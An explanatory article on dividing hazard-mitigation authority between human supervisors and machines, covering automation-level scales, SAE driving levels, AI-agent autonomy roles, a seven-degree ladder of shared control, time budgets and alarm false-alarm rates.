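# Degrees of shared control between a human supervisor and a machine in run-time hazard mitigation

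## What has to be done when a hazard appears during operation

Run-time hazard mitigation means keeping a machine from doing harm when something goes wrong during operation. For example, an automated car may lose a sensor, a delivery drone may run short of power over a town, or a robot arm may swing toward a bench as someone reaches across it. Engineers remove many hazards at the design stage, but the rest have to be dealt with as they arise. In many machines, the control system and a human supervisor can both do this. The division of work between them ranges from a person doing everything by hand to a machine that needs nobody during the event.

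Suppose a car is on the motorway and its front tyre is losing air. The pressure loss is a hazard, a state or event that can lead to harm if nobody acts. The crash that might follow is the mishap, the harm itself. Slowing down and steering onto the hard shoulder are mitigations, actions during operation that lower the risk from an active hazard. Once the car stands well clear of the traffic, it is in a safe state, where the remaining risk is acceptably low. The driver is the supervisor, the person who oversees the machine and may have to act on a hazard. For a driverless taxi, the supervisor may sit in a control room in another city. Authority is the power to decide on a mitigation or carry it out, including the power to stop the other party's mitigation. If the car can brake by itself and the driver can cancel the braking, both hold some authority over the same action.

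Official definitions of a hazard are often wider. The US military standard MIL-STD-882E, quoted in *System Safety* in the online systems engineering handbook SEBoK, covers any "real or potential condition" that could lead to a mishap, including damage to property and the environment as well as death and injury. The distinction between real and potential is central to handling hazards during operation. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a pedestrian. A collision with a pedestrian is possible wherever cars drive in public, but the hazard stays latent until a particular car fails to slow down properly and a particular pedestrian is near. It then becomes a hazardous event, which leads to harm only if nobody gets it under control. The probability of harm therefore depends on how often the source of the hazard shows itself,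 how long the machine operates where harm is possible, and how likely it is that someone or something can control the event, which is the factor run-time mitigation mainly affects.

### Five functions

Handling an active hazard takes five functions: detecting it; assessing how serious it is, how fast it is developing and what else is wrong at the same time; choosing a mitigation; carrying it out; and confirming that the risk has fallen and deciding when normal work can resume. A person or a machine can perform any of these functions, and they can divide the five between them. In the tyre example, a pressure sensor might detect the problem, the driver might assess it, choose a mitigation and carry it out, and a mechanic might then check the wheel.

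*YAP* (Gleirscher, 2020), a paper on a research tool for deriving safety controllers from hazard analyses, uses a coarser split into detection, mitigation and resumption, and has the engineer assign these steps to named parts of the system. In its example of a factory work cell, an operator lays a work piece on a bench, and a robot arm fetches it, holds it for welding and brings it back. One hazard is that the operator's arm and the robot are at the bench together. The cell's sensors detect this from a light barrier and the robot's position. The robot arm then goes into a monitored stop without asking the operator, but part of the mitigation still depends on the operator, whom the cell signals to step away. Once the operator has gone, the robot may resume, but only if no other hazard makes normal operation unsafe.

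Detection should be treated as a separate function because a hazard can be active without anyone knowing about it. Gleirscher's model distinguishes between a hazard being active and its being known, and in one illustrative setting the range finder misses one in twenty entries into the cell. Choosing a response is also a separate function. When a person is inside the guarded area, the controller can keep the robot moving under speed and distance limits, put it into a monitored stop, or trigger an emergency stop. The engineer scores each option for how much it disrupts production, how much of a nuisance it is to the operator, and how much effort it takes. Whoever has the authority to choose weighs these factors against each other and against the danger.

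### When a state counts as safe

The last function needs a criterion to check against. Gleirscher (2017), in *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles*, defines a safe state as any state whose risk lies below a budget *b*, but this definition does not specify who sets *b*. A budget of zero is unrealistic. As Nolte and colleagues point out, engineering standards define safety as freedom from *unacceptable* or *unreasonable* risk, and a car that avoided every risk would provide much less of the mobility people want it for.

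Stopping a machine is sometimes enough to make it safe. *Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (2017) describes an unmanned vehicle that shields road workers on the hard shoulder of German motorways. Its safe state is simply to halt, and this simplicity helped make the project feasible. For vehicles with a wider range of functions, it is hard to define a safe state for every scenario.

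Kröger and Brettin (2026) show in *Automated vehicles* how hard it is for private self-driving cars to reach a safe state. When such a car cannot continue, regulations require it to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped or degraded state. "Minimal" means the lowest risk available, which may still be too high. For example, a car's best option may be to stop in a motorway lane, in the path of traffic at full speed. Even a stop on the shoulder can become unsafe when the traffic around it changes.

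After such a stop, a remote supervisor has to work out what caused it and whether to leave the car there, return it to traffic or let it limp to a better place. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 possible reasons, from sensor faults and flash ice to events the designers never considered. If the car limps on, the radio link may drop halfway, the fault may send the car into the next lane, and nearby drivers may not expect a stationary car to move. There may be cases where neither staying nor moving is acceptable. The supervisor also has to rely mainly on information from the car that has just failed. EU rules let a fully automated car leave its minimal risk condition only after a self-check, a person or both have confirmed that the cause is gone, but the manufacturer decides the procedure. Kröger and Brettin worked through five of the reasons in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight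 people, so their results show what can arise but not how often.

### Hazards as phases

The discussion so far has covered one hazard at a time, but in practice hazards tend to occur in combination. *From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning* (Gleirscher and Kugele, 2017) presents a model that handles these combinations.

Each hazard is in one phase at a time. It can be inactive, active or mitigated, and there may be several mitigated phases because there may be several ways to respond. A further phase records that the hazard has contributed to a mishap, and the model allows no return from it. A mitigated hazard may need further action before it becomes inactive. In *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019), a car that follows another too closely can brake, which makes the hazard inactive. A car with a damaged battery can drive to a repair shop and stop there, which makes it safe with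 respect to the battery, but the hazard is only mitigated until the battery is repaired.

The risk state is the list of every hazard's current phase. One risk state is better than another if no hazard is in a worse phase and at least one is in a better phase. An action that leads to a worse state is an endangerment, and an action that leads to a better one is a mitigation. The controller searches a map of these states for the lowest-risk path from the present state to the safest possible state, which is one it can reach through mitigations when no strictly better state is reachable. That state is the safest only among those on the map, which leaves out any hazard the engineers failed to list.

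Gleirscher and Kugele work through a car that is leaving a tunnel by an exit, with the autopilot on, the driver in the seat and a crossing ahead. Hazard A is a fault in an autopilot sensor. Hazard L is a software fault in the lane-keeping part of a simpler driver-assistance system, which serves as the autopilot's backup. One path through their model runs like this:

| Event | Kind of action | Hazard A | Hazard L |
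|---|---|---|---|
| The autopilot drives normally | – | inactive | inactive |
| The autopilot's sensor fails | endangerment | active | inactive |
| The simpler assistance system takes over | mitigation | mitigated | inactive |
| The lane-keeping software fails | endangerment | mitigated | active |
| Both systems drop out and the driver steers | mitigation | mitigated | mitigated |

If both faults are active and nobody responds, the model's mishap is a fatal high-speed collision.

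The sensor fault is active in the second row and the lane-keeping fault in the fourth, and neither state is better than the other by the rule above. Deciding which is more urgent requires estimates of probability and severity as well as the phases, so assessment involves more than reading a list of alarms. Gleirscher's *Risk Structures* adds severity estimates so that any two states can be ranked, but notes that a machine built this way follows a disputed kind of ethics, always choosing the least bad expected outcome, and that those outcomes are hard to predict.

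The car can also respond to the sensor fault by handing control to the driver, with or without some assistance left running, instead of falling back on the simpler system. The fault counts as mitigated in every case, but with the simpler system in charge, a second fault can still lead to the collision under automatic control. A handover to the driver rules that out, so Gleirscher and Kugele rate the remaining risk after it as marginal. They name the driver steering with some assistance as a safest possible state. That state depends on the driver, however, and they then add a third hazard, a driver who is looking sideways with both hands off the wheel.

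A mitigation can also cause damage or be unavailable. A robot that detects an object slipping can grip harder, but Gleirscher points out that this may break the object. If the brake has failed, braking is no longer an option in a near-collision. Whoever chooses a mitigation has to check that it is still possible and consider at least its immediate consequences.

### How many states there are

The map of states grows quickly as causal factors are added. Gleirscher's 2017 paper models a car driving itself in ordinary conditions with ten causal factors, a term that covers root causes, hazards and near-mishaps. Examples are a sensor fault, an inattentive driver, low fuel, bad weather and an obstacle in the path. Combining the ten factors gave 7,128 reachable states and 51,984 transitions. Counting only the direct ways into danger leaves 112 states and 372 transitions. For a car creeping through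 a traffic jam with three factors, one run of the model had nine states.

A driver faces far fewer than 7,128 decisions, because the car is in one state at a time, with about seven transitions leading out of it on average, and a person would treat many of the states alike. Gleirscher also left out probabilities, so the figures measure the variety of cases and not how often a driver would meet each one. The difficulty for a supervisor under pressure is identifying the car's current state, which determines the available transitions. Getting one factor wrong, such as not noticing that the backup power is also gone, means choosing from the wrong set. The model's driving situations include a request for the driver to take over, which can leave someone to work all this out without having been following the situation.

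Software can search thousands of states in the time a person needs to look up, but only states that its designers included. Kröger and Brettin's list has a separate group for the states that designers left out. A person may recognise a hazard that nobody has listed, which is the main reason to consider sharing the work, but this helps little if the person has no time to look.

### The time budget

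The time budget is the time between the first detectable sign of a hazard and the last moment at which a mitigation still works. For a car and a stationary obstacle it takes two lines of arithmetic. Suppose the car travels at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the obstacle becomes detectable 150 m ahead, and the brakes slow the car by 6 m/s². The stopping distance is

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{30^2}{2 \times 6} = 75\ \text{m},$$

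which leaves 75 m to cover before braking must begin. At 30 m/s that takes 2.5 seconds. Detecting the obstacle, assessing it and choosing to brake all have to fit into those 2.5 seconds, together with any delay before the brakes bite.

The time budget depends on speed and road conditions. At 30 m/s on a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of deceleration, the car needs 112.5 m to stop and the budget shrinks to 1.25 seconds. At 20 m/s on a dry road, it is nearly six seconds. Braking after the deadline makes the mishap less severe but no longer prevents it. A driver travelling at 30 m/s on the dry road who starts braking one second late still hits the obstacle, at about 19 m/s.

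Other hazards leave different amounts of time to respond. The leaking tyre may allow minutes. A car stranded on the hard shoulder may have long enough for a supervisor to call a mechanic, but if the same car stops in a motorway lane, the supervisor has to decide at once, having only just started looking at the screen. Who is better placed to act also depends on the function. A machine may have to brake before any person could react, while a person may still be the better judge of whether to drive on afterwards. Who holds authority therefore has to be settled for each of the five functions and each hazard, rather than with a single "automatic" or "manual" setting for the whole machine.

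## From existing scales of automation to seven degrees of shared control

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed ten levels of automation at a time when most people thought of a system as either automated or not. They worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on underwater vehicles with mechanical arms, which an operator controls from a distance with a computer's help. Nobody at the time knew how to build a vehicle that could do such work alone, and the levels were a way to get some of the benefits of automation without one. Researchers still use the levels, though they have also divided, renamed and criticized them. For example, *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) matches its own five levels to ranges on the 1978 scale.

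### Ten levels for one decision

Most people know the scale in a condensed form, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reprint before criticising it. In outline it runs as follows:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; every decision and action is the human's |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Cuts the options down to a few |
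| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the human approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a limited time |
| 7 | Acts, and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only when asked |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only when it chooses to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human |

Levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the computer narrows the choice, and levels 7 to 9 differ in what it tells the operator about the action. The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for safety because an operator's failure to respond blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

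Even at level 1, a machine may do the physical work. PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, describes this level as the human doing the whole task "except for actual operation by machine". An operator who moves a lever to close an underwater valve has carried out the action, even though motors turn the valve. Carrying out a mitigation in the seven degrees likewise means giving the command that makes it happen.

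The original table was more detailed than the condensed one. It ran to three pages and, as Johnson and colleagues describe it, had columns for the human and the computer, with arrows between them. It broke the interaction into requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human about it. Its title limited the scale to "a single elemental decisive step". Later users dropped the columns and applied the numbers to entire machines. Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

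The scale has two gaps when applied to hazards. It begins when someone already knows there is a decision to make, so an operator who spots a leak unaided and one alerted by an alarm are both at level 1. Its table also lists no function for stopping the machine, as Johnson and colleagues noticed, although the original wording of level 6 has the computer inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The condensed version changed plenty of time to a restricted time, which leaves the supervisor in a much weaker position.

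### Scales that separate the functions

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divide a task into monitoring displays, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it. Each level in their taxonomy is a way of assigning these functions to the human, the computer or both. For example, the computer might generate the options and implement the one the human selects. In an experiment with thirty people, they found that the effect of automation depends on which function the computer takes over.

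A year later Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave each function its own level of automation. Their four stages are acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and a system can be highly automated at one stage and much less so at another. With the leaking tyre, a sensor measures the pressure and software estimates how long the tyre will last, so acquisition and analysis are highly automated. Decision and action are not highly automated if the dashboard only displays the estimate and the driver steers onto the hard shoulder. Adding a recommended speed would raise the level of the decision stage only. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far. They stress that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them.

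Their four stages correspond to four of the five functions of hazard mitigation: detecting, assessing, choosing and carrying out. Neither taxonomy has a separate category for the fifth, confirming and resuming, which matters for a car that stops by itself but needs a person to release it.

### Driving levels and user roles

The best-known descendant of these scales is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), from the engineering association SAE International. It defines six levels of automation for cars, from 0 to 5. The April 2021 edition is still in force, but a successor is in committee draft, according to the project page of the same title at DIN, the German standards body.

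J3016 deals with the real-time part of driving, meaning steering, speed control, watching the road and responding to what happens there. Choosing a destination lies outside it. Five questions determine the level:

- Does the system control either steering or speed? (Level 1)
- Does it control both at once? (Level 2)
- Does it also watch the road and respond to events? (Level 3)
- Does it also handle the fallback, which is the response when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it was designed for? (Level 4)
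- Can it do all this wherever and whenever a human could drive? (Level 5)

SAE International assigns the level to the engaged feature, so one car can have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 traffic-jam feature. The level depends on the feature's design, not on how people behave. A driver who stops watching the road with cruise control on is neglecting the role of driver but still has it.

The standard covers only sustained driving, so it excludes emergency braking, stability control, lane keeping assistance and all warnings, which act briefly and leave the driver's role unchanged. This is sensible for describing who drives, but it leaves out many of the systems whose only purpose is to respond to hazards. A car with emergency braking and a car without it are both at Level 0 when no other system is engaged.

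The boundary is easy to get wrong. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, a study of how people use and criticise J3016, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) give lane keeping assistance as an example of Level 1, although SAE International excludes it by name. They seem to mean the sustained kind that keeps a car centred, which SAE International calls lane centring and places at Level 1. The paper also cites research in which inconsistent descriptions left even researchers unsure of a system's level.

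For AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what the user does:

- An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. The agent may suggest actions but does not execute them until the operator approves.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
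- A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. The consultant can pause the agent but may have no means of taking control.
- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a sign-off for a consequential action.
- An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues run the same example, a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, through all five levels, keeping the model and tools the same and changing only the user's role. From this they argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, since a very capable agent that must ask before every step has little autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts their user roles and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels.

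### The seven degrees

The seven degrees of shared control combine parts of these scales, and no standard uses exactly this list. The approval and the veto come from Sheridan and Verplank, the division into columns comes from the two function-based taxonomies, and the rule that the design determines the role comes from SAE International. The column on silence makes explicit a difference that is only implicit in the 1978 scale.

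| Degree | Detects | Assesses | Chooses | Carries out | Confirms and resumes | If the human stays silent | Who can stop whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual handling | human | human | human | human | human | no mitigation | only the human acts |
| 2. Warning | machine | human | human | human | human | no mitigation | only the human acts, and can ignore the warning |
| 3. Advice | machine | both | machine recommends, human decides | human | human | no mitigation | only the human acts, and can reject the advice |
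| 4. Consent | machine | both | machine proposes, human approves | machine | either | no mitigation | the human can block the machine |
| 5. Veto | machine | both | machine, unless the human objects | machine | either | mitigation starts after a set time | the human can stop the machine before it starts |
| 6. Override | machine | machine | machine | machine | either | mitigation starts at once | the human can interrupt or reverse the machine's action |
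| 7. Full autonomy | machine | machine | machine | machine | machine, though a human may authorise a later restart | mitigation starts at once and continues to a safe state | safety needs no human stop; the machine may delay or refuse a takeover |

Level 1 of the 1978 scale becomes Manual handling or Warning, depending on who detects the hazard. Levels 2 to 4 become Advice, level 5 becomes Consent and level 6 becomes Veto. Levels 7 to 9 are harder to translate because they describe what the computer reports, but not whether anyone can still intervene. If the supervisor learns of the action in time to interrupt it, and the design relies on this, the degree is Override. A computer at level 9 may not report at all, in which case the supervisor can't interrupt in practice, even if the design permits it.

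In degrees 1 to 4 of the table, the machine starts no mitigation until a human acts, while in degrees 5 to 7 it goes ahead even if the supervisor is silent. A silent supervisor may approve of the mitigation, or may have fainted, looked away or lost the radio link, and the machine often cannot distinguish these cases. The designer therefore has to decide in advance whether an unwanted mitigation or a missing one would do more harm.

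In the column for confirming and resuming, "either" means that the rest of the row does not determine whether the person or the machine does this. For example, an emergency stop may be fully automatic while the restart waits for a person.

The last column also covers machines that can stop people from taking control. Up to Level 3 of J3016, the system disengages immediately when the user asks. At Levels 4 and 5, it may delay disengaging, and a manufacturer may prevent the user from taking over the fallback if doing so reduces crash risk.

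### Placing a system

Six yes/no questions place a system on the ladder. They apply to one hazard at a time:

1. Does the safety of the response rely on a human being ready to act during the event? If not, the degree is **Full autonomy**.
2. Can the machine start the mitigation without a human's approval? If not, go to question 4.
3. Does it first wait a set time for an objection? If so, the degree is **Veto**; if not, it is **Override**.
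4. Does the machine carry out the mitigation once a human approves? If so, the degree is **Consent**.
5. Does it recommend one or more mitigations? If so, the degree is **Advice**.
6. Does it report the hazard? If so, the degree is **Warning**; if not, it is **Manual handling**.

If the human and the machine can act on the same control at the same moment, the system also has blended control, which needs a separate entry.

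Question 1 is whether safety relies on someone switching the machine off, not whether someone can, since almost every machine can be switched off. Feng and colleagues give even the observer an off-switch, and call the agent at that level fully autonomous. If the agent works in a sealed test environment where its mistakes cannot affect anyone, safety does not depend on the switch, and the degree is Full autonomy. The degree is Override if the same agent handles a company's live database and the safety plan assumes that someone will press the switch when it starts deleting the wrong records.

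If the designers of emergency braking that a driver can cancel count on the driver to cancel a false alarm, the answers to questions 1 and 2 are both yes. The car does not wait before braking, so the degree is Override. A security program that announces it will lock a suspicious account in sixty seconds unless an analyst objects is at Veto. None of the five roles for AI agents is defined by such a countdown, so the ladder can describe an arrangement that the roles do not name.

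An approver's agent operates at more than one degree within a single session. Before the work begins, the user can specify which actions need a sign-off. An action on that list, such as deleting a folder, is at Consent. Any other action goes ahead without a sign-off. It is at Override if the design relies on the user to watch and intervene, and at Full autonomy if the design relies on nobody to catch an error.

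### One hazard and one function at a time

SAE Level 3 shows the same thing in cars. At this level the system does all the driving within its design conditions, and the person in the driver's seat need not supervise it. That person must, however, be ready to drive when the car issues a takeover request, a demand to resume control within a stated time. The user must also notice certain failures in the car without a request. The different hazards then fall on different rungs:

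| Hazard while a Level 3 feature is driving | Who detects it | Who chooses and carries out the mitigation | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car ahead brakes in a traffic jam | the system | the system | Full autonomy |
| A radar sensor fails | the system | the user, after a takeover request | Warning |
| Another part of the car fails and the system does not report it | the user | the user | Manual handling |
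| The user does not answer a takeover request | the car | the car stops in its path, if it has this function | Full autonomy |

The car is Level 3 in every row. That level correctly describes the driving feature, but it doesn't specify who deals with a particular hazard. The degree of shared control also depends on the human's role. A Level 2 system may slow down for the braking car in the first row in the same way, but its driver must watch the road and step in when the system gets it wrong, so the degree for that hazard is Override.

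In SAE International's example in the second row, the car slows down and continues driving for several seconds after the request. The machine performs a temporary mitigation by itself, and the human then chooses a lasting one, either driving on manually or stopping the car. A request that gives no cause is a limited warning, because the user still has to find out what has failed.

The degree of shared control can also depend on the car's surroundings. Some Level 3 features can pull over by themselves only when there is a clear shoulder next to the car. With such a feature, a radar failure is at Full autonomy beside a clear shoulder but at Warning on a bridge without one. The description of a hazard therefore has to include enough of the situation to determine what the machine can do about it.

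The degree may also change from one function to the next. For example, resuming automated driving once the radar works again is a new decision. The user decides whether to engage the system, but the system permits this only within its design conditions. The human proposes and the machine can refuse, which is the reverse of Consent. No row of the ladder covers this case, so it can only be recorded in the column on who can stop whom. A full classification is therefore a grid with hazards down the side and functions across the top. A single degree is shorthand for a row of this grid in which the functions follow the standard pattern.

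Such a grid could grow as quickly as Gleirscher's map of risk states. In practice, many hazards share an arrangement, so a designer can group them. One group might be obstacles within braking range, another sensor faults the car can diagnose, and a third faults it cannot. Only the exceptions to a group then need separate attention.

### Why blended control is a separate dimension

All seven degrees assume that the human and the machine take turns. Either the machine reports and the human decides, or the machine acts and the human interrupts. In blended control, both operate the same control at once. An example is haptic shared control, in which driver and machine both apply force to the steering wheel and each can sense the other's force. Kim and colleagues list it among the forms of cooperation that J3016 covers poorly. Some researchers turned to a later version of Sheridan's ten levels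 to fill this gap, but according to the same paper, that scale has also caused confusion in practice.

A simple way to combine two steering commands is a weighted average:

$$u = \alpha\,u_H + (1-\alpha)\,u_M,$$

where $u_H$ is the human's command, $u_M$ the machine's, and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1 that sets the human's share. Suppose a hazard lies ahead in the lane, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the machine steers 10 degrees to the left. If the driver holds the wheel straight, which counts as a command of zero, the car steers 5 degrees to the left. Doing nothing has halved the mitigation without stopping it or letting it through. If the driver steers 10 degrees to the right, the commands cancel and the car heads straight for the hazard, although each of the two manoeuvres might have avoided it.

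None of the entries in the column on silence describes blended control, which can also be combined with several degrees. For example, a car may help to steer continuously and still need the driver's approval to change lanes. Treating blended control as a separate degree between Consent and Override would hide both the share $\alpha$ and who may change lanes, so it is better to record it next to the degree.

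### The objection from interdependence

Johnson and colleagues reject levels of autonomy as a basis for designing human-machine teams. They think designers should ask what the human and the machine need from each other, not how independent the machine is. To show how little a designer may learn from a level number, they use an altered version of the old level 6, in which the machine selects an action and starts it after the human approves. This machine is semi-autonomous on the scale, at six out of ten. But it is fully autonomous in the sense that it can do every part of the task itself, and not autonomous at all in the sense that it acts only on the human's direction.

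They also doubt that the levels form an order. If the machine filters the list of options and the human cannot see what is missing, the machine may have more power than the human, even though selecting an action looks like a more powerful role than listing the options. Under Advice, for example, a remote supervisor who sees only the recommendation to stop in the lane, although the car could still reach the shoulder, formally makes the decision but has little influence on it. SAE International describes its own levels as nominal, meaning that they are names rather than ranks, but Kim and colleagues observe that people still rank them.

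The seven degrees are ordered by formal authority only, not by safety, quality or influence. Going down the table from Manual handling to Consent, the mitigation depends on fewer human acts. From Veto to Full autonomy, it needs no human act to start, and the human's role in preventing or undoing it shrinks.

Some of the other objections are no longer convincing when each level applies to one function for one hazard. Johnson and colleagues criticize people for applying levels to whole activities, mixing different kinds of action and ignoring context. The original scale was for a single decisive step, and the grid returns to that. Their point about timing still holds, because a veto requires the supervisor to watch and judge while the machine counts down, and the table has no column for this work.

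Their alternative fills part of that gap. For each step, they list what the human and the computer depend on each other for. To approve an action, the human needs to see the action, the reasoning behind it and the computer's confidence in it. To start the action, the computer needs the approval and any constraints. If a designer lets the computer go straight from finding options to selecting one without waiting for a request, the lists show that the human can no longer direct the selection or see the options. A change of level number would not have shown either loss. A designer can use both methods, the ladder to settle who has authority over a hazard and the lists to find out what each party must know to use that authority.

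Johnson and colleagues also object that levels give designers no guidance. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, replies that the 1978 report was never meant to give any. This is a fair defence of the report, but it does not help anyone who picks a level and expects the design to follow from it. The seven degrees have the same limit, since they describe an arrangement without recommending one.

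### High control together with high automation

On a scale that runs from human control to computer control, more of one means less of the other. Shneiderman (2020) disputes that this trade-off is necessary and puts automation and human control on separate axes. He argues that designers should aim for high levels of both, which he expects to produce more reliable, safe and trustworthy applications.

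An extension of Gleirscher's factory cell illustrates his point. The robot arm still stops by itself when a person comes to the bench, but the operator also sets the stopping distance before the shift, can see which sensor triggered a stop, and approves each restart. Automation and human control are both high, and a single number for the whole cell could not show both. The grid can, by placing carrying out the stop at Full autonomy and resuming at Consent. Setting the distance lies outside the ladder because it takes place before any hazard appears, but it can give a supervisor a great deal of control without any action during the event.

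The trade-off still applies when the two parties disagree about the same action at the same moment. If the robot is stopping and the operator wants it to keep moving, only one can prevail, and a second axis does not change this. Shneiderman's distinction is still useful within a single degree. Of two systems at Veto, one that shows a proposed mitigation and its reasons on a clear display gives its supervisor far more control than one that records the proposal in a log that nobody reads.

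### Degrees or a continuous measure

A critic might also ask why there should be seven degrees and not a continuous quantity. Veto is the obvious case, because the time allowed for an objection can have any length. Let $B$ be the time budget, $t_M$ the time the machine needs to detect and assess the hazard and choose a mitigation, and $t_H$ the time the supervisor needs to notice the proposal, judge it and object. A waiting time $w$ gives a working veto only if

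$$t_H \le w \le B - t_M.$$

In the motorway example the time budget was 2.5 seconds. If the machine needs half a second, the wait $w$ can be at most 2 seconds, which is too short for a supervisor who needs 3 seconds to object. If a drone has a budget of 60 seconds and the machine needs 5, any wait between 3 and 55 seconds gives the same supervisor enough time.

A wait shorter than $t_H$ turns the veto into an Override at best, because the machine starts before the human can object. If the wait is longer than $B - t_M$, the mitigation comes too late unless the human can approve it early, which makes the arrangement Consent in practice. A description of the system should therefore include the three times and the budget as well as the label "Veto". The calculation also supports keeping categories. The waiting time varies smoothly, but its consequences for the supervisor change abruptly at $t_H$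 and again at $B - t_M$, and silence either lets a mitigation start or blocks it. A number is the better description for blended control, because the share $\alpha$ is continuous.

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, takes a middle course. He keeps the stages and levels he helped to define and uses an overall "degree of automation" in a model of trade-offs. With this model he answers some of Kaber's doubts about using stages and levels in design. A combined measure is convenient for comparing whole systems, but it loses too much detail for hazard mitigation, because a machine that detects hazards well and never acts could score the same as one that acts quickly on poor information.

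Jamieson and Skraaning go further than Kaber. They question whether levels of automation reliably predict anything or help people design and operate highly automated systems, and they describe such frameworks as suffering a "crisis of confidence". If they are right, it would be a mistake to infer from a system's degree how well its supervisor will perform. A finer scale would not fix this, because they doubt the link between the scale and human performance. The seven degrees avoid this objection only if people use them to state who may do what, and get predictions from experiments on the actual system.

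### What a ladder still does well

A ladder of levels is useful because it gives people a short common vocabulary. Kim and colleagues held a three-hour workshop with seven experts from research, government and the car industry, and also analysed media reports and owners' manuals. They found that buyers, manufacturers and policymakers all use the J3016 levels to communicate, although the levels have been criticised. They also concluded that a clearly better taxonomy is hard to propose. Seven experts are a small sample, but this conclusion fits the history of the field, in which replacements have tended to cause new confusion.

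Naming the supervisor's role also reveals gaps that a general promise of human oversight would hide. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, cite a study in which some people working with AI agents misunderstood when they had to take over. Answering the six questions cannot prevent such misunderstandings, but a designer who has no answers for a given hazard cannot tell the user what to do about it.

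Finally, a ladder makes it possible to set an upper limit. Feng and colleagues propose certificates, issued by an outside body, that state the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. A new tool or environment would require renewal, since either can change how the agent behaves. For hazards, such a limit might allow a machine to stop a process at Override but restart it only at Consent. However, a limit on the degree does not by itself limit the danger. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only one simple approval to do something risky may be about as dangerous as one that needs none.

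## Manual handling, warnings and advice: the human acts

At the first three degrees of shared control, the machine may report a hazard or recommend a response, but a person has to carry out the mitigation within the time budget.

### Manual handling

Under Manual handling, a person has to look at the evidence of a hazard, such as a pressure gauge reading or a radar picture, and recognise what it means. People do this better when they are operating the equipment themselves than when they are only watching it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, an essay on operators of automated industrial plants, observes that manual operators notice abnormal behaviour in the variables they use for control, though they may miss it in others. She also cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on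 it.

The operator also needs the skill to respond, and manual skills fade without practice. Bainbridge points out that operators need these skills most when they have to step in, because something is probably wrong with the plant and unusual actions are required. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is beyond control. Manual handling therefore suits slow hazards in equipment that a person is actively running, but it is a poor fallback for a machine that normally runs itself.

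### Warnings

Under Warning, the machine compares its readings with a limit and sounds an alarm when they cross it. The human must notice the alarm, work out what it refers to, choose a mitigation and carry it out. A car's takeover request is a warning that the driver must respond to within a limited time.

This chain can break before anyone decides anything. The alarm may be too quiet, or it may be one of twenty that start together. Bainbridge remarks that many flashing red lights will confuse operators rather than help them. She also asks who will notice when the alarm system itself stops working, since a silent panel looks the same whether the plant is running normally or the alarm has failed.

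The commonest complaint about alarms, however, is that people hear them and ignore them. Some simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose an alarm detects 99% of hazards, gives a false alarm in 1% of the checks where there is no hazard, and looks for something that is present in one check out of 10,000. A million checks then include 100 hazards, of which the alarm catches 99. The other 999,900 checks produce 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real. In general, with detection rate $d$, false-alarm rate $f$ and hazard frequency $p$, the share of real alarms is

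$$\frac{dp}{dp + f(1-p)}.$$

At one check a minute, the operator would hear about 14 false alarms a day and one real alarm a week. The alarm is very accurate by most standards, but harmless checks outnumber hazards so heavily that even a small false-alarm rate makes most alarms false.

A designer can raise the threshold, so that the alarm needs stronger evidence before it sounds. This removes false alarms at the price of missed hazards. The first row below is the alarm just described, and the other two use invented rates to illustrate the exchange:

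| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms per million checks | Missed hazards per million checks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | 9,999 | 1 | 1% |
| Higher | 90% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 8% |
| Highest | 70% | 0.01% | 100 | 30 | 41% |

Waiting for a second reading also cuts false alarms. If the errors are independent, requiring two alarms in a row lowers the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% and the detection rate only to 98%, so about half of the alarms are real. But the second check uses part of the time budget, and the errors are often not independent, since a dirty sensor will probably give the same wrong reading twice.

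People can be wrong to ignore an alarm even when it is usually false. If 1% of alarms are real, responding every time is still worthwhile when a missed hazard is more than about 100 times as bad as a needless response, as a missed hotel fire easily is. But the 14 false alarms a day teach the operator to ignore the alarm, and the harm of doing so becomes visible only when a real one comes.

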